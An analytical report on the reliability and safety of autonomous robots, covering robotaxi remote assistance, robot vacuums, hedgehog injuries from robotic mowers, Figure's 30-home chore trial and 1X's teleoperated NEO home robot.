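The obvious remedy for the Cruise failure is to keep a car still after it hits a pedestrian until a remote worker confirms it can move. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), this could have avoided the dragging entirely. It would also leave more cars blocking traffic, and Koopman suspects Cruise designed its cars to clear the lane quickly because stranded robotaxis had brought it so much criticism. A blocked lane is clearly the smaller risk after a collision with a person, but it may not be at a dark traffic light, where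 the blocked vehicle could be an ambulance. No single fallback stop is right for both situations, so the car must correctly interpret at least part of a scene it has already failed to interpret.

Workers' mistakes don't seem to have caused either event. The wrong answer about the Austin school bus, three weeks after the power cut, is a clearer example of that danger. Long queues could lead to more such mistakes if workers feel rushed.

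### Remote staff and who is driving

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey began investigating how driverless car companies use remote workers. His staff's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, says these workers' role had been largely unknown to the public until then.

Waymo (2026) disclosed that month that it had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one agent for every 43 cars, and about 34 rides per agent per hour. The total includes a special team, based only in the US, that works with emergency responders and manages the aftermath of collisions. All agents need a driver's license and must pass background checks and drug tests.

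These numbers suggest that Waymo's cars don't often need help, but they don't show how many extra agents the company could call in. Suppose a power cut made 1,000 cars send one request each, and each answer took a minute. All 70 agents would need about 14 minutes to answer them, leaving nobody free for the other 2,000 cars. Many of the 1,000 cars would then reach another traffic light without power.

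With 43 cars each, the agents also can't watch every car all the time. *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* distinguishes between a person who makes a decision when the car requests one and a supervisor, who must step in even without a request. Cruise's car had no supervisor, on board or remote. A safety driver could have kept it from moving.

Waymo describes its agents' work as "advice, not control". The car steers and brakes itself, whereas in teleoperation a distant person controls the machine's movements directly. Waymo's approach has a safety advantage because the car can brake for a child who runs into the road without waiting for video to reach an office and a command to come back.

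Remote workers' advice can cause harm even when the car controls its own movement. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, Koopman says it is "not quite true" that remote workers aren't drivers, because they decide things like whether a traffic light is red. The car in Austin controlled its own wheels too, but any measure of the service's safety should count the worker's wrong answer as part of the driving.

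The distinction also affects who is accountable. In a presentation, Koopman (2026) asked whether police could give a remote worker a sobriety test, and whether holding one responsible might require extradition. Waymo's drug tests and licensing rules partly address this concern, but they are the company's own checks, and police at a crash can't question an agent in another country as they would a driver at the scene.

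After the power cut, Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could knock out mobile networks along with the traffic lights, and then no number of remote agents would help. Each car would have to find a safe place to stop on its own, on streets that might be full of rubble, people and fire engines.

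## Robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers

People have bought millions of robot vacuums even though they often fail, partly because a stalled vacuum only blocks a patch of carpet, whereas a stalled robotaxi can block an ambulance. Robotic lawn mowers make similar mistakes about what is in front of them, but their spinning blades make those mistakes more dangerous.

### Socks, cords and pet waste

Robot vacuums mostly get stuck on cords, socks, toys and raised thresholds. A cord or sock winds around the brush, and the robot stops until somebody frees it. Thresholds stop robots that can't climb them. The top model in Vacuum Wars' *The Best Robot Vacuums of 2026*, a ranking of more than 205 robots, crossed one 57 millimeters high. A vacuum that runs daily and gets stuck one time in ten needs freeing about three times a month. That is only 90% reliability, or one nine, but many people would still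 find the robot worth having.

Pet waste is a rarer but much worse problem. It doesn't jam the brush, so the robot keeps going and can spread the waste along a route designed to cover the whole floor. CNN's *The new Roomba uses AI to avoid smearing dog poop* quotes an owner who said her office looked like "a murder scene, but with poop". The household threw out a rug, some power cords and the vacuum, which her husband had tried and failed to clean. The robot had not detected anything wrong, so it did not make the fallback stop that would have saved the rug.

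iRobot, which makes the Roomba, first tried sensors for pressure and odor, according to Apartment Therapy's *Good News*. When those didn't work, it turned to software that recognizes waste in pictures, and needed a large library of examples to train it. Employees photographed their own pets' waste from different angles, and the company made fakes out of Play-Doh. Colin Angle, the chief executive, put the number of fakes at "many, many thousands" (Ubergizmo (2021) carried the remark).

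Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua recommend much the same method for cars. The method suited iRobot because customers had already identified the failure and engineers could safely let a robot run into a fake obstacle.

The resulting model, the Roomba j7+, went on sale in 2021 for $849, according to Hagerty in *The newest Roomba is finally smart enough to avoid pet poop*. iRobot promised to replace any j7+ that failed to avoid solid pet waste, but did not offer to replace soiled rugs. In the European terms, iRobot limited the offer to cat and dog waste, the original owner and the first year. If one customer in 50 made a claim, the promise would cost about $17 per robot sold, even at the full retail price. A company could therefore afford the guarantee with a fairly unreliable detector, as long as each failure cost it no more than a replacement robot.

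### How well current vacuums avoid obstacles

Independent tests show large differences between models. RTINGS gives the j7+ 8.4 out of 10 for obstacle handling in its *iRobot Roomba j7+ Robot Vacuum Review* (2021, updated July 2025). In mid-2025, Vacuum Wars ran vacuums through five courses containing fake pet waste, toys, cloth, cords and a mixture of these. Most failed at least one course, but the Roborock Saros 10R got a perfect score. CNET's course has three pieces of fake pet waste, a lamp cord, a pet toy and a sock. One piece of waste is in a corner, so a robot can avoid it only by leaving the corner dirty. Seven models scored zero out of six on this course, according to Techwalla's *How Robot Vacuums Are Tested*.

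These tests are useful for choosing a vacuum, but they are too short to measure rare failures. CNET runs each setup three times, which gives nine encounters with fake waste. A robot that avoided all nine could still have a failure rate above 25%, at the 95% confidence level used for cars. RTINGS also repeats its test three times because obstacle avoidance isn't always consistent, as it explains in *Test Bench 1.0*. RTINGS puts the same objects in the same places every time, according to *Our Robot Vacuum Tests*. This makes the comparison fair, but it can't show how a robot copes with a dark hallway or a patterned rug.

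Suppose a million homes have pets and a robot vacuum, and each robot encounters pet waste on the floor four times a year. If the robots avoid it 95% of the time, each household will have one smeared floor every five years on average, and the million homes together will have 200,000 a year.

Customers can put up with this because robot vacuums are light and weak, their owners can pick them up, and stopping is almost always safe. Owners also make the job easier by clearing the floor first. But robot vacuums can still cause harm. In 2015, one in South Korea sucked in the hair of a woman who was asleep on the floor, and paramedics had to free her. A vacuum's lithium-ion battery can also catch fire, and a weak motor doesn't limit that harm.

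### Robotic mowers and hedgehogs

Hedgehogs are small, low to the ground and active mostly at night, when some owners leave their mowers running. In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021) drove 18 models of mower at hedgehogs that had died in Danish rescue centers. They tested each model 12 times, using hedgehogs of four sizes in three positions, and usually started the mower three meters away.

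In 216 tests, no mower avoided touching a hedgehog, not even the models with cameras or ultrasonic sensors. None detected the young animals that weighed under 200 grams. In 36 tests, a young animal was small enough to pass beneath the blades without visible injury.

In 107 of the other 180 tests, the mower bumped the hedgehog and turned away. In the remaining 73, it drove over the animal. European safety rules require the blades to stop when something lifts the mower. In 28 of the 73 tests, the hedgehog had clipped spines at worst. In the other 45, the blades caused injuries ranging from small punctures to severed legs, disembowelment and one partial decapitation.

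| Type of mower | Avoided the hedgehog without contact | Injured the hedgehog |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed blades | 0 of 50 tests | 27 of 50 (54%) |
| Pivoting blades | 0 of 130 | 18 of 130 (14%) |
| No skid plate | 0 of 142 | 44 of 142 (31%) |
| Skid plate | 0 of 38 | 1 of 38 (3%) |

A mower that fails to recognize a hedgehog makes the same kind of mistake as a vacuum that fails to recognize a sock, but the harm depends on the blade and on what protects the animal from it. All 18 mower models tested failed equally at perception, yet seven never injured a hedgehog, while four did so in 64% to 89% of their tests. Pivoting blades fold away when they hit something harder than grass, and a skid plate shields them from hard objects.

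The table doesn't prove that any one feature makes a mower safe. Only five models had fixed blades, and the model with the highest injury rate had pivoting ones. Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues found no clear effect of any single feature in a second round of tests (*Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, 2023). But only two of the 19 models in that round had fixed blades, so the tests could easily have missed an effect of blade type.

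The risk of injury was highest for hedgehogs about 7 centimeters tall. Smaller ones may fit under the blades, while taller ones may push against the front of the mower and make it turn. One mower turned away without touching the hedgehog, but drove over it when the team repeated the test. The researchers suspect that the mower had detected a larger object the first time, such as their camera. They also reported that the newer models generally did less harm.

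Because dead hedgehogs can't react to a mower, the researchers also observed 50 live ones near a mower with its blades removed, according to idw, a German science news service. The animals often ran away or stood upright, and the most common posture, at 43%, was standing with the snout tucked in. Their reactions varied more than campaigners for mower restrictions usually suggest when they say that hedgehogs curl up instead of fleeing.

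### A safety test for mowers

Rasmussen and colleagues want to add a hedgehog test to the European safety standard for robotic mowers. A mower would face two sizes of hedgehog dummy, 60 times each, and would fail if it caused a single injury. To earn a "safe for hedgehogs" label, it would also have to turn away every time after at most a bump.

This would be much more demanding than three runs past a fake deposit, but by the 3/r rule, 60 clean runs show only that a mower injures fewer than about one in 20 hedgehogs of that size. Green members of the German parliament report in their motion *Igel vor Mährobotern wirksam schützen* (Ebner, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) that people in Germany bought 110,000 robotic mowers in the first four months of 2025. If each of those mowers met one hedgehog a year, an injury rate of one in 20 would mean 5,500 injured hedgehogs a year.

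Nobody knows how many hedgehogs robotic mowers injure. *Occurrence and Characteristics of Cut Injuries in Hedgehogs in Germany* (Berger, 2023) collected reports of 370 hedgehogs with cuts. At least 47% died, or 59% of those whose fate was known. String trimmers and other tools also cause cuts, though SmartHome Kompass' *47 % der verletzten Igel sterben* attributes all 370 cases to robotic mowers. German noise rules forbid the other tools on Sundays, so if they caused most of the injuries, fresh wounds should be less common then. Berger found no significant difference between days of the week. This is consistent with robotic mowers causing many of the injuries, but the sample was too small to settle the question.

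At least 60% of the hedgehogs had been injured more than 12 hours before anyone found them. A customer whose robot vacuum ruins a rug can complain to iRobot the same day, but a mower's owner may never learn that it hurt an animal, so manufacturers hear much less about these injuries.

### Bans on mowing at night

German cities have responded by narrowing the mowers' operating domain, as Waymo did when it took its cars off freeways. Cologne banned robotic mowing at night in October 2024. Leipzig, Düsseldorf and many other places followed, according to Gruppe BIBS/Robert Glogowski's *Einführung eines Nachtfahrverbots für Mähroboter zum Schutz des Europäischen Igels* (2026), a motion to Braunschweig's city council. The City of Mainz's *General ruling on the use of robotic lawnmowers remains in force* (2026) forbids using the mowers from half an hour before sunset to half an hour after sunrise.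 In the district of Helmstedt, violators can be fined up to €25,000, or up to €50,000 if a hedgehog is hurt.

These bans barely inconvenience owners, who can mow during the day, but the bans are hard to enforce. Cologne told Karlsruhe's city government that it had received no reports of violations, but this could mean that owners obey or that nobody checks. In November 2026, the government of the Swiss canton of Bern opposed a night ban, partly because it lacks the staff to enforce one, according to Tierwelt's *Mähroboter und Igel* (2026). It also prefers the existing law because that law punishes harm rather than risky behavior. That argument is weak because most injured hedgehogs are found half a day later or not at all, and few wounds can be traced to a particular mower. The cantonal parliament has yet to decide.

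Ebner and colleagues propose a better solution in which manufacturers block night mowing in the software of new machines from 2027 and update many existing ones for free. Some manufacturers already offer such a setting. GARDENA's *Mähroboter* describes one that keeps the mower parked from dusk to dawn. It also describes a five-second delay before the blades start, which gives an animal sheltering under the mower time to leave.

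But hedgehogs are sometimes active by day, so mowers still need to detect them. Ebner and colleagues report that five models tested in Germany in 2025 didn't avoid hedgehogs reliably, but newer ones do much better, especially those that combine cameras with laser sensors. In 2026, the manufacturer eufy showed a mower with a thermal camera meant to recognize hedgehogs in the dark.

### What changes when a robot has arms

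A robot that lifts, pours and heats can be as harmless as a vacuum or as dangerous as a mower, depending on the task. If it misjudges the position of a bowl by a few centimeters while pouring cereal, it spills cereal on the floor. The same mistake with boiling water can scald a child. A mower has one dangerous tool, which its designers can fit with a guard, but a household robot may pick up a knife, a kettle and a pan of hot oil in the same evening.

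Some of the mower's protections should still work for a robot in the kitchen. For example, the robot could use a kettle with a locking lid or a stove that switches off when nobody is in the kitchen. Making the robot weak is less practical, since it has to lift a full pot. Stopping is also less dependable, because oil on a lit burner keeps getting hotter after the robot stops.

The success of robot vacuums suggests that people will tolerate frequent failures if the failures do little harm and are easy to notice. It doesn't show how many burns people would accept from a kitchen robot. Owners also won't notice every serious mistake a kitchen robot makes. If it undercooks chicken, the people who eat the meal may not fall ill until a day or more later, and they may blame something else.

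## Figure's test of household robots in 30 unfamiliar homes

General household robots cannot yet reliably do common chores in unfamiliar homes. The most detailed evidence comes from Figure, a California maker of humanoid robots. Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in robots running its new Helix 2.5 software. On September 17, 2026, the company reported that the robots had completed 237 of 420 chores, or 56%. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, calls this progress but sees "a substantial gap between demonstrations and dependable household work".

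In each trial, a robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed. These are among the most ordinary household chores, but they are still hard for robots. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*, which describes an earlier version of the software, explains that objects in a living room lie in unpredictable places, furniture leaves only narrow paths, towels and pillows change shape, and many movements require both hands.

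### The rules of the test

The test was zero-shot, meaning Figure had collected no training data in those homes or on the objects used. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박, 2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI developers, describes the setup. Figure bought or borrowed the toys, towels and bedding beforehand, then an AI model and human reviewers checked that none of them had appeared in the training data for the chores. The sofas, beds and folding surfaces belonged to the homes. Before each trial, staff scattered the toys, dropped the towels in creased heaps or messed up the bed.

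Figure had trained a separate version of the software for each chore, using examples from other places, and kept each version unchanged in all 30 homes. The test therefore measured whether a robot could do a learned chore in a new home. As *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from Tencent's technology news service 腾讯科技, points out, it didn't measure whether a robot could work out an unfamiliar chore by itself.

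Figure gave no partial credit. A robot that put 14 of 15 toys in the basket failed, as did one that folded every towel but dropped one beside the basket. Robots had one minute per toy, three minutes per towel, and one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended and counted as a failure.

| Chore | What the robot had to finish | Without pretraining | Helix 2.5 |
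|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying the living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making a bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners at the head of the bed, duvet spread out | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Both versions learned the chores from the same examples. The only difference was that Helix 2.5 had first trained on Index, Figure's large collection of recorded human behavior. The gap of 202 successes is far too large to be luck, so this pretraining clearly helped. Figure's text gives 9% for the version without pretraining, but the counts in its chart come to 8.3%.

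None of the three chores makes up more than 1.9% of Index, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). The software may still have seen a lot of them, because Index grows by about 35 minutes of human experience every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day, and 1.9% of one day's growth would be about 960 hours.

### Why tidying was the hardest chore

Tidying had the lowest success rate largely because it has the most steps. If a robot has the same independent chance of success with each item, it has to succeed with each toy about 94% of the time to finish 14 toys 40% of the time. The same calculation gives 89% for each towel and 91% for each pillow or duvet corner. Helix 2.5 therefore succeeds with single objects roughly 90% of the time (one nine), and it seems to handle toys slightly better than towels.

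Long chores require much more reliability at each step. The robot now mishandles about one toy in 16. To clear a room of 14 toys 99.9% of the time, it could mishandle only one in 14,000, unless it notices and corrects its mistakes.

Helix 2.5 can correct some of its mistakes. In a demonstration video described in 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), the robot failed to grip the last object and tried again from another angle. It tidied that room in about a minute and a half, but took more than five minutes to fold four towels. Robots in the test also stepped back to change their stance, or walked around the bed to finish from the other side.

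### How precise the 56% is

If the 420 trials were independent, the usual 95% interval for the success rate would run from 52% to 61%. But each home had about 14 trials, and a low bed or a slippery table could cause several of them to fail. Fourteen trials in one home therefore provide less information than one trial in each of 14 homes.

Statisticians allow for such grouping by multiplying the variance of the estimate by

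1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of trials per home and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same home. If ρ is 0.1, the multiplier is 2.3. The 420 trials are then worth about 183 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 49% and 64%. If ρ is 0.2, they are worth about 117, and the interval runs from 47% to 65%. In the extreme case, where the robot always succeeds in some homes and always fails in the others, they would be worth only 30. That can't be what happened, because the robots had at least one success in every home, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026).

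No such interval covers homes unlike the 30 that Figure rented. The writer for 极客公园 thought those homes still looked like well-lit showrooms. Figure also supplied the clutter, whereas a family's own would include objects nobody chose for a test, such as a half-eaten sandwich or a charging cable under the blanket.

Most owners would want more than one chore done. If failures on the three chores were independent, a robot would tidy, fold and make the bed successfully about 17% of the time, the product of the three success rates. If failures cluster in difficult homes, the chance is higher, but it can't exceed the 40% success rate for tidying alone.

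### The distance to 99.9%

The number of nines is −log₁₀ of the failure rate, so a failure rate of 44% is about 0.36 nines. A robot given one chore a day would fail about three times a week at that rate, compared with about once in three years at a 99.9% success rate.

Pretraining multiplied the success rate by more than six, but it only roughly halved the failure rate, from 92% to 44%. To reach 99.9% success, Figure has to cut failures by a further factor of about 436, which would take about eight more reductions of the same proportion. By the 3/r rule, showing that a robot had reached 99.9% would take about 3,000 chores in a row without a failure, seven times as many as Figure ran.

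Figure expects more data to provide the next improvements. It trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, the largest eight times the smallest. With each doubling of the data, the models got better at predicting the robot's next movement. Figure used the first three models' results to forecast the fourth's prediction error and missed by 0.54% of the total change.

That forecast is impressive, but it concerns predicted movements, and nobody yet knows how closely these correspond to finished chores. In driving, Xu and colleagues found that a similar measure agreed only loosely with people's ratings of the car's choices. For finished chores, the comparison has only two points, one without Index and one with it, too few to show the shape of a curve.

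A comparison with Figure's previous software, Helix 02, suggests that new surroundings may not be the main obstacle. Helix 02 learned from data collected where it would work. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate at a single site with half as much data on the chore. If practice in the same room gave Helix 02 no advantage, many of the failures must come from the difficulty of the chore itself. The comparison is imperfect because Helix 02 had different pretraining, but it suggests that Figure still has common problems to fix before rare ones become the main cause of failure.

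### Objections from competitors

Two developers of rival systems criticized the results. Tony Zhao, co-founder of Sunday Robotics, wrote that useful work requires generalization and reliability, and drew attention to the 183 failures. Nikolai Ensslen, former chief executive of the robotics company Synapticon, argued that the results prove that robots trained by imitation can't generalize, by which he means working in a new place every time.

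Ensslen's standard is too strict, since people don't succeed every time in a new place either. A rise from 8% to 56% in homes the robots had never entered is hard to explain unless something they had learned carried over. Zhao's objection is stronger because Zhao accepts that some learning carried over but still doubts that anyone could leave such a robot to work alone.

Zhao's company, Sunday, had a higher success rate on a narrower task. Its ACT-2 system folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. 极客公园 cautions that this isn't directly comparable with Figure's result, because each of Sunday's trials involved one garment and each of Figure's involved four towels and a basket. Counting single items narrows the gap, but Sunday's robot still failed with only one garment in 112, compared with about one towel in nine for Figure's. Some of the remaining gap may be due to the surroundings, because Figure's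 robots worked in homes they had never seen.

Liu Shaoshan, who studies robotics at a research institute in Shenzhen, thinks Helix 2.5 shows real progress in generalization but is clearly too unreliable to sell (苏, 2026, *居家机器人，何时进家门？*). The hardest part of housework, in his view, is continuing to do it safely and reliably as the home changes, rather than any single movement.

### Other robots and other surroundings

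Physical Intelligence, another Californian robotics company, had moved its robots into new homes more than a year earlier. Its paper *π0.5* (2025) describes generalization, rather than agility, as the biggest challenge in robotics. In a kitchen that was not in its training data, a robot running π0.5 followed instructions to close the cabinets, put items in a drawer, wipe up a spill and place dishes in the sink. A later model, π0.7, can also do multi-stage tasks with kitchen appliances in unfamiliar places, and can transfer skills from one type of robot to another.

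These results cover a wider range of chores than Figure's test, but Figure's is more useful for judging reliability because it measures how often whole chores failed across 30 homes.

Minor disturbances can still make some robots fail. At the 2026 World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, China, a robot dog was supposed to find lost objects, but the crowd around the stand disrupted the demonstration. 辰聪 (2026), in *机器人进家门？*, quotes the entrepreneur Zhao Pu, who says that a robot trained to open parcels with a box cutter would never think of using a key, and that a robot recognizes only the particular stool it trained on. His claim about stools is too pessimistic for the best current systems, since Helix 2.5 often folded towels it had never seen. His point about the key is harder to dismiss, because Figure's test changed the objects but not the way to do the chore.

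Robots do better in standardized surroundings. At a Siemens factory in Nanjing, robots that carry 23-kilogram bins succeed more than 94% of the time, according to 辰聪. That is only slightly better than one nine (90%), even though the bins, route and pace stay the same. Some Chinese companies therefore plan to start in hotels and laundries, where the tasks are clearer and robots can gather experience before they enter homes.

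People in the industry nevertheless expect robots to reach ordinary homes in three to five years, 苏 reports. They expect the first ones to patrol the home, fetch things, do simple tidying or help older people with everyday needs. Tidying was the chore at which Helix 2.5 failed most often.

### The home contest in Beijing

In August 2026, the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing held a home contest for the first time. Tao (2026) reports in *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* that 38 teams competed in a smart apartment for up to 300 points: 75 for tidying the living room, 100 for folding clothes, and 125 for washing and hanging laundry. At some point a voice told the robot to stop, bring in a parcel and then return to its chores. Each robot had 30 minutes, according to 王, 高 and colleagues (2026) in *叠衣服做家务 人形机器人开启赛前冲刺训练 记者探营*.

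Robots lost points for collisions, dropped items and crossing boundaries. If a person intervened, the judges treated the whole run as remote control and halved its score, so a run worth 240 points would earn 120. Figure would have recorded a safety intervention as a failure, so teams could earn a respectable score with a robot that would have failed Figure's test.

辰聪 writes that robots in the apartment cut into the casings of a wardrobe and a washing machine, and that some pulled off door handles. This is a brief remark in an opinion column, which doesn't give the number of incidents. 北京新闻广播's *走入家庭场景机器人大赛* (2026), a short and enthusiastic item from Beijing's news radio, describes steady, fluid movements and mentions no damage. Both accounts could be accurate, since a robot can move smoothly and still pull too hard on a handle. The damage is plausible, but there is too little information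 to estimate how often it happened.

A single score can hide such damage. Suppose one robot finishes every chore but loses 20 points for pulling off a door handle, while a more careful robot loses 50 for leaving some laundry unhung. The first robot scores higher, 280 to 250, although most households would prefer unhung laundry to a broken door handle.

Contest judges at least look for some kinds of harm. In the hotel event, they considered collisions as well as completed tasks, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026). In the restaurant event, robots could lose points for spilling too much of a drink or setting a microwave timer more than a minute off the required five minutes.

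### Failing at a chore and doing harm

Figure's success rates don't show how harmful the 183 failures were. A toy left under the sofa, a towel folded too slowly and a robot about to fall on somebody would each count as one failure.

The 237 successes could also include harm that the rules didn't count. A robot that made the bed but scratched the bed frame would pass if the pillows and duvet were in place and nobody had stepped in. Staff were ready to stop a robot before it did damage, and in a home without them, a mistake might have continued.

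Outsiders can't get the missing information from the published video. Adcock (2026), Figure's founder, posted four hours of video from the rented homes, but the 87 successful towel trials alone would last over seven hours at more than five minutes per set of towels. The video therefore can't show the whole test unless Figure sped it up.

Even if the robots harmed nothing in all 420 trials, the 3/r rule would show only that they cause harm in fewer than about one in 140 chores. A household that gave its robot three chores a day could still have nearly eight harmful incidents a year. Some might be scratches and others burns, but the test is too short to show how common each would be.

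A robot that finishes more chores by retrying can also cause more damage, for example by pulling at a stuck door until the handle breaks. Suppose a robot succeeds at a chore on 60% of its attempts, and each attempt has a 1% chance of damaging something. If it can try up to three times, it will finish the chore 94% of the time. But it will make 1.56 attempts on average, so the expected damage rises from 1 incident per 100 chores to about 1.6.

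Owners will also use a more reliable robot more often. If the robot in this example does one chore a day and attempts each chore only once, it will cause about four damaging incidents a year. If its owner trusts the improved version with five chores a day, that version will cause about 28. The owner may also stop watching the robot, which would make incidents harder to interrupt.

Some improvements should reduce both failures and harm. A robot that judges distances better will miss fewer towels and knock over fewer glasses. Others, such as limits on how hard a robot can pull or how fast it can move near a child, make failures less harmful but not less frequent.

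Waymo's cars have a low rate of injury crashes even though they don't behave correctly in every situation. Similarly, a household robot could be safe to live with even if it leaves half the toys on the floor. A robot that makes every bed perfectly could still be too dangerous to leave alone with a toddler. To measure its robot's safety, Figure would have to record damage, injuries and safety interventions separately from unfinished chores, and record them for successful chores too.

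## The 1X NEO: a home robot with a human operator in reserve

1X, a humanoid maker founded in Norway and now based in California, sells a home robot called NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month for at least six months. Human help is part of the product, whereas Figure counted a trial as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. 1X advertises that NEO "works autonomously by default" and that the owner can book a 1X employee to guide it remotely through any chore it doesn't know. The company can therefore take orders for a general home robot before its software is reliable, and use its customers' chores to improve that software.

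### A light robot with a soft body

NEO is 5 feet 6 inches tall and weighs 66 pounds (30 kilograms), about half as much as its competitors, according to the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). Its motors pull on cords that work like tendons, which keeps the moving parts light and lets a limb give way when pushed. A soft plastic lattice surrounds the hardware, with a washable suit on top, and the joints have no gaps that could pinch a finger.

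1X also lists a "head injury criterion" below 250. Car safety engineers use this score to rate how hard a collision jolts the head. For a steady deceleration of *a* times gravity lasting T seconds, the score is T × a^2.5. Over 15 milliseconds, a score of 250 corresponds to about 49 times gravity. The US limit for an adult dummy in a frontal car crash is 700, which corresponds to about 74 times gravity over the same period. 1X's specifications don't describe the collision that produced its score, which makes the low number less reassuring. A slow swing of the arm and the robot falling onto a child would give very different scores.

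1X says NEO should be able to open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights on its first day in a home. The specifications limit each arm to 18 pounds and a carried load to 55 pounds, but they set no limits for heat or sharp edges. The weight limits exclude few dangerous jobs, since a full kettle weighs about six pounds and a carving knife less than one.

A ban on hot, heavy and sharp objects would protect people much better. It would rule out most cooking and ironing but still allow laundry, tidying and much of the dishwasher work. The robot would still have to recognize which objects the ban covers. A pan that came off the stove five minutes ago looks the same as a cold one, and a drinking glass becomes sharp if the robot drops it and it breaks.

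### Orders and deliveries

1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) reports that customers booked 10,000 robots within five days of the launch in October 2025. Under 1X's *PRE-ORDER TERMS*, a pre-order only puts a customer on a waitlist for an invitation to buy. At $200 each, 10,000 deposits come to $2 million, compared with $200 million if everyone paid the full price.

Reports conflict on whether any customer has received a robot. Contrary Research's *1X*, a profile for investors, states that the company "has started initial consumer deployments". But two articles published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in late August 2026, *孙正义，盯上了人形机器人公司1X* and *豪掷400亿元！孙正义惨亏割肉后，又“接盘”机器人了*, reported that no customer had one yet. A month later, 辰聪 wrote that deliveries had slipped from 2026 to the first quarter of 2027.

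The profile may be counting robots in employees' homes, because in April 1X was giving its staff priority so they could test NEO. Probably no paying customer had a NEO at the end of September, and few are likely to have received one since. NEO therefore has almost no record of ordinary use from which to calculate a failure rate.

### What reviewers saw

Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO before the launch. It put forks in a dishwasher, wiped a table, folded her sweater and brought her water from a fridge. A 1X employee wearing a virtual reality headset controlled all of this from another room. Briefly's *That $20,000 viral humanoid home robot?*, a short summary of the coverage, adds that NEO almost fell over while closing the dishwasher and struggled to open the refrigerator. Компьютерра reports that when the hosts of the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* tried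 NEO, it lost its balance and couldn't pick an object up from the floor, and a person again had to finish the chores.

The evidence that NEO can do chores alone comes from 1X. In its launch video, the company labeled two scenes as autonomous, one of NEO answering the door and one of it putting away dishes. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) quotes 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, replying that everything the video presented as AI was "100% autonomous". That may well be true, but a robot that succeeds once in ten attempts can still produce a perfect clip if the crew keeps filming. 1X did at least label those scenes. Of the ten videos from six robot makers that Token Runner checked, only three, all from Figure, came with a clear statement that the robot was acting by itself.

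The software and hardware have improved since then. In January 2026, 1X introduced a model that generates a video of what the robot should do next and translates it into movements. A 1X researcher quoted in The Robot Report said the model could turn "any prompt into a fully autonomous robot action", even for unfamiliar tasks. In July, the company showed new hands that can screw in a light bulb, pick up a coin and sense when an object is slipping. 爱范儿 explains that if a grape starts to slip, the hand can turn its fingers or wrist instead of squeezing harder. Better hands should break fewer glasses, but Vargas (2026) cautions in *Home robots can already walk* that they still need reliable control software.

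None of these demonstrations came with a success rate like Figure's 56%. A short clip also covers only part of a chore. Crowe points out in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid* that laundry includes emptying pockets, treating stains, sorting, washing, drying, folding and putting the clothes away. A robot that managed each of these seven steps nine times in ten would finish the job less than half the time.

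### How an operator session works

1X calls the service Expert Mode. The owner chooses a chore in an app and picks a time. If the owner has given permission, a 1X employee connects to the robot at that time, and lights on its head change to show that a session is under way. The operator sees the room through NEO's cameras while wearing a headset, which Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* identifies as a Quest 3, a consumer model. The operator does the chore by moving the robot's arms with a controller in each hand.

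According to 1X's product page, the employee can "remotely supervise" the robot. In the Journal's test, the operator teleoperated the robot rather than just supervising it. Waymo's remote staff, by contrast, only give their cars advice.

1X then uses the session as training data. The recording pairs what the cameras saw with what the operator did, and the software learns to produce similar movements in similar scenes. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025) doubts that this will ever lead to practical autonomy and calls the product "nothing but a scam". That is too harsh, because Børnich openly told the Journal that operators would do much of the early work, and Figure's results show that robots can use learned skills in new homes. But doubts about the data are reasonable. If 10,000 robots each had one hour-long session a week, 1X would collect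 520,000 hours a year, about as much as Figure's Index gains in ten days. 1X's recordings would have the advantage of showing the robot's own hands at work in its customers' homes.

Expert Mode sessions may contain few of the failures that matter most. 辰聪 quotes Li Xiang, who trains models at a rival home robot company, as saying that today's teleoperation data contains "only success, no failure". A careful operator rarely knocks over a glass, so the software gets few examples of how to react when one tips. Owners will also book help mostly with the chores they need most often. Expert Mode should therefore make NEO better at common situations well before it helps with rare ones.

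Owners also can't predict when a jar will break or a toddler will walk in, so they can't book help for these rare situations as they can for laundry. If NEO gets into trouble while working alone, a session booked for the next day won't help.

### Privacy

Buyers of the first robots have to accept that 1X employees may see them and their homes. Børnich argues that the company can't improve the product without its customers' data. Owners can have the software blur people and can mark rooms as off limits, and the operator can connect only at the agreed time.

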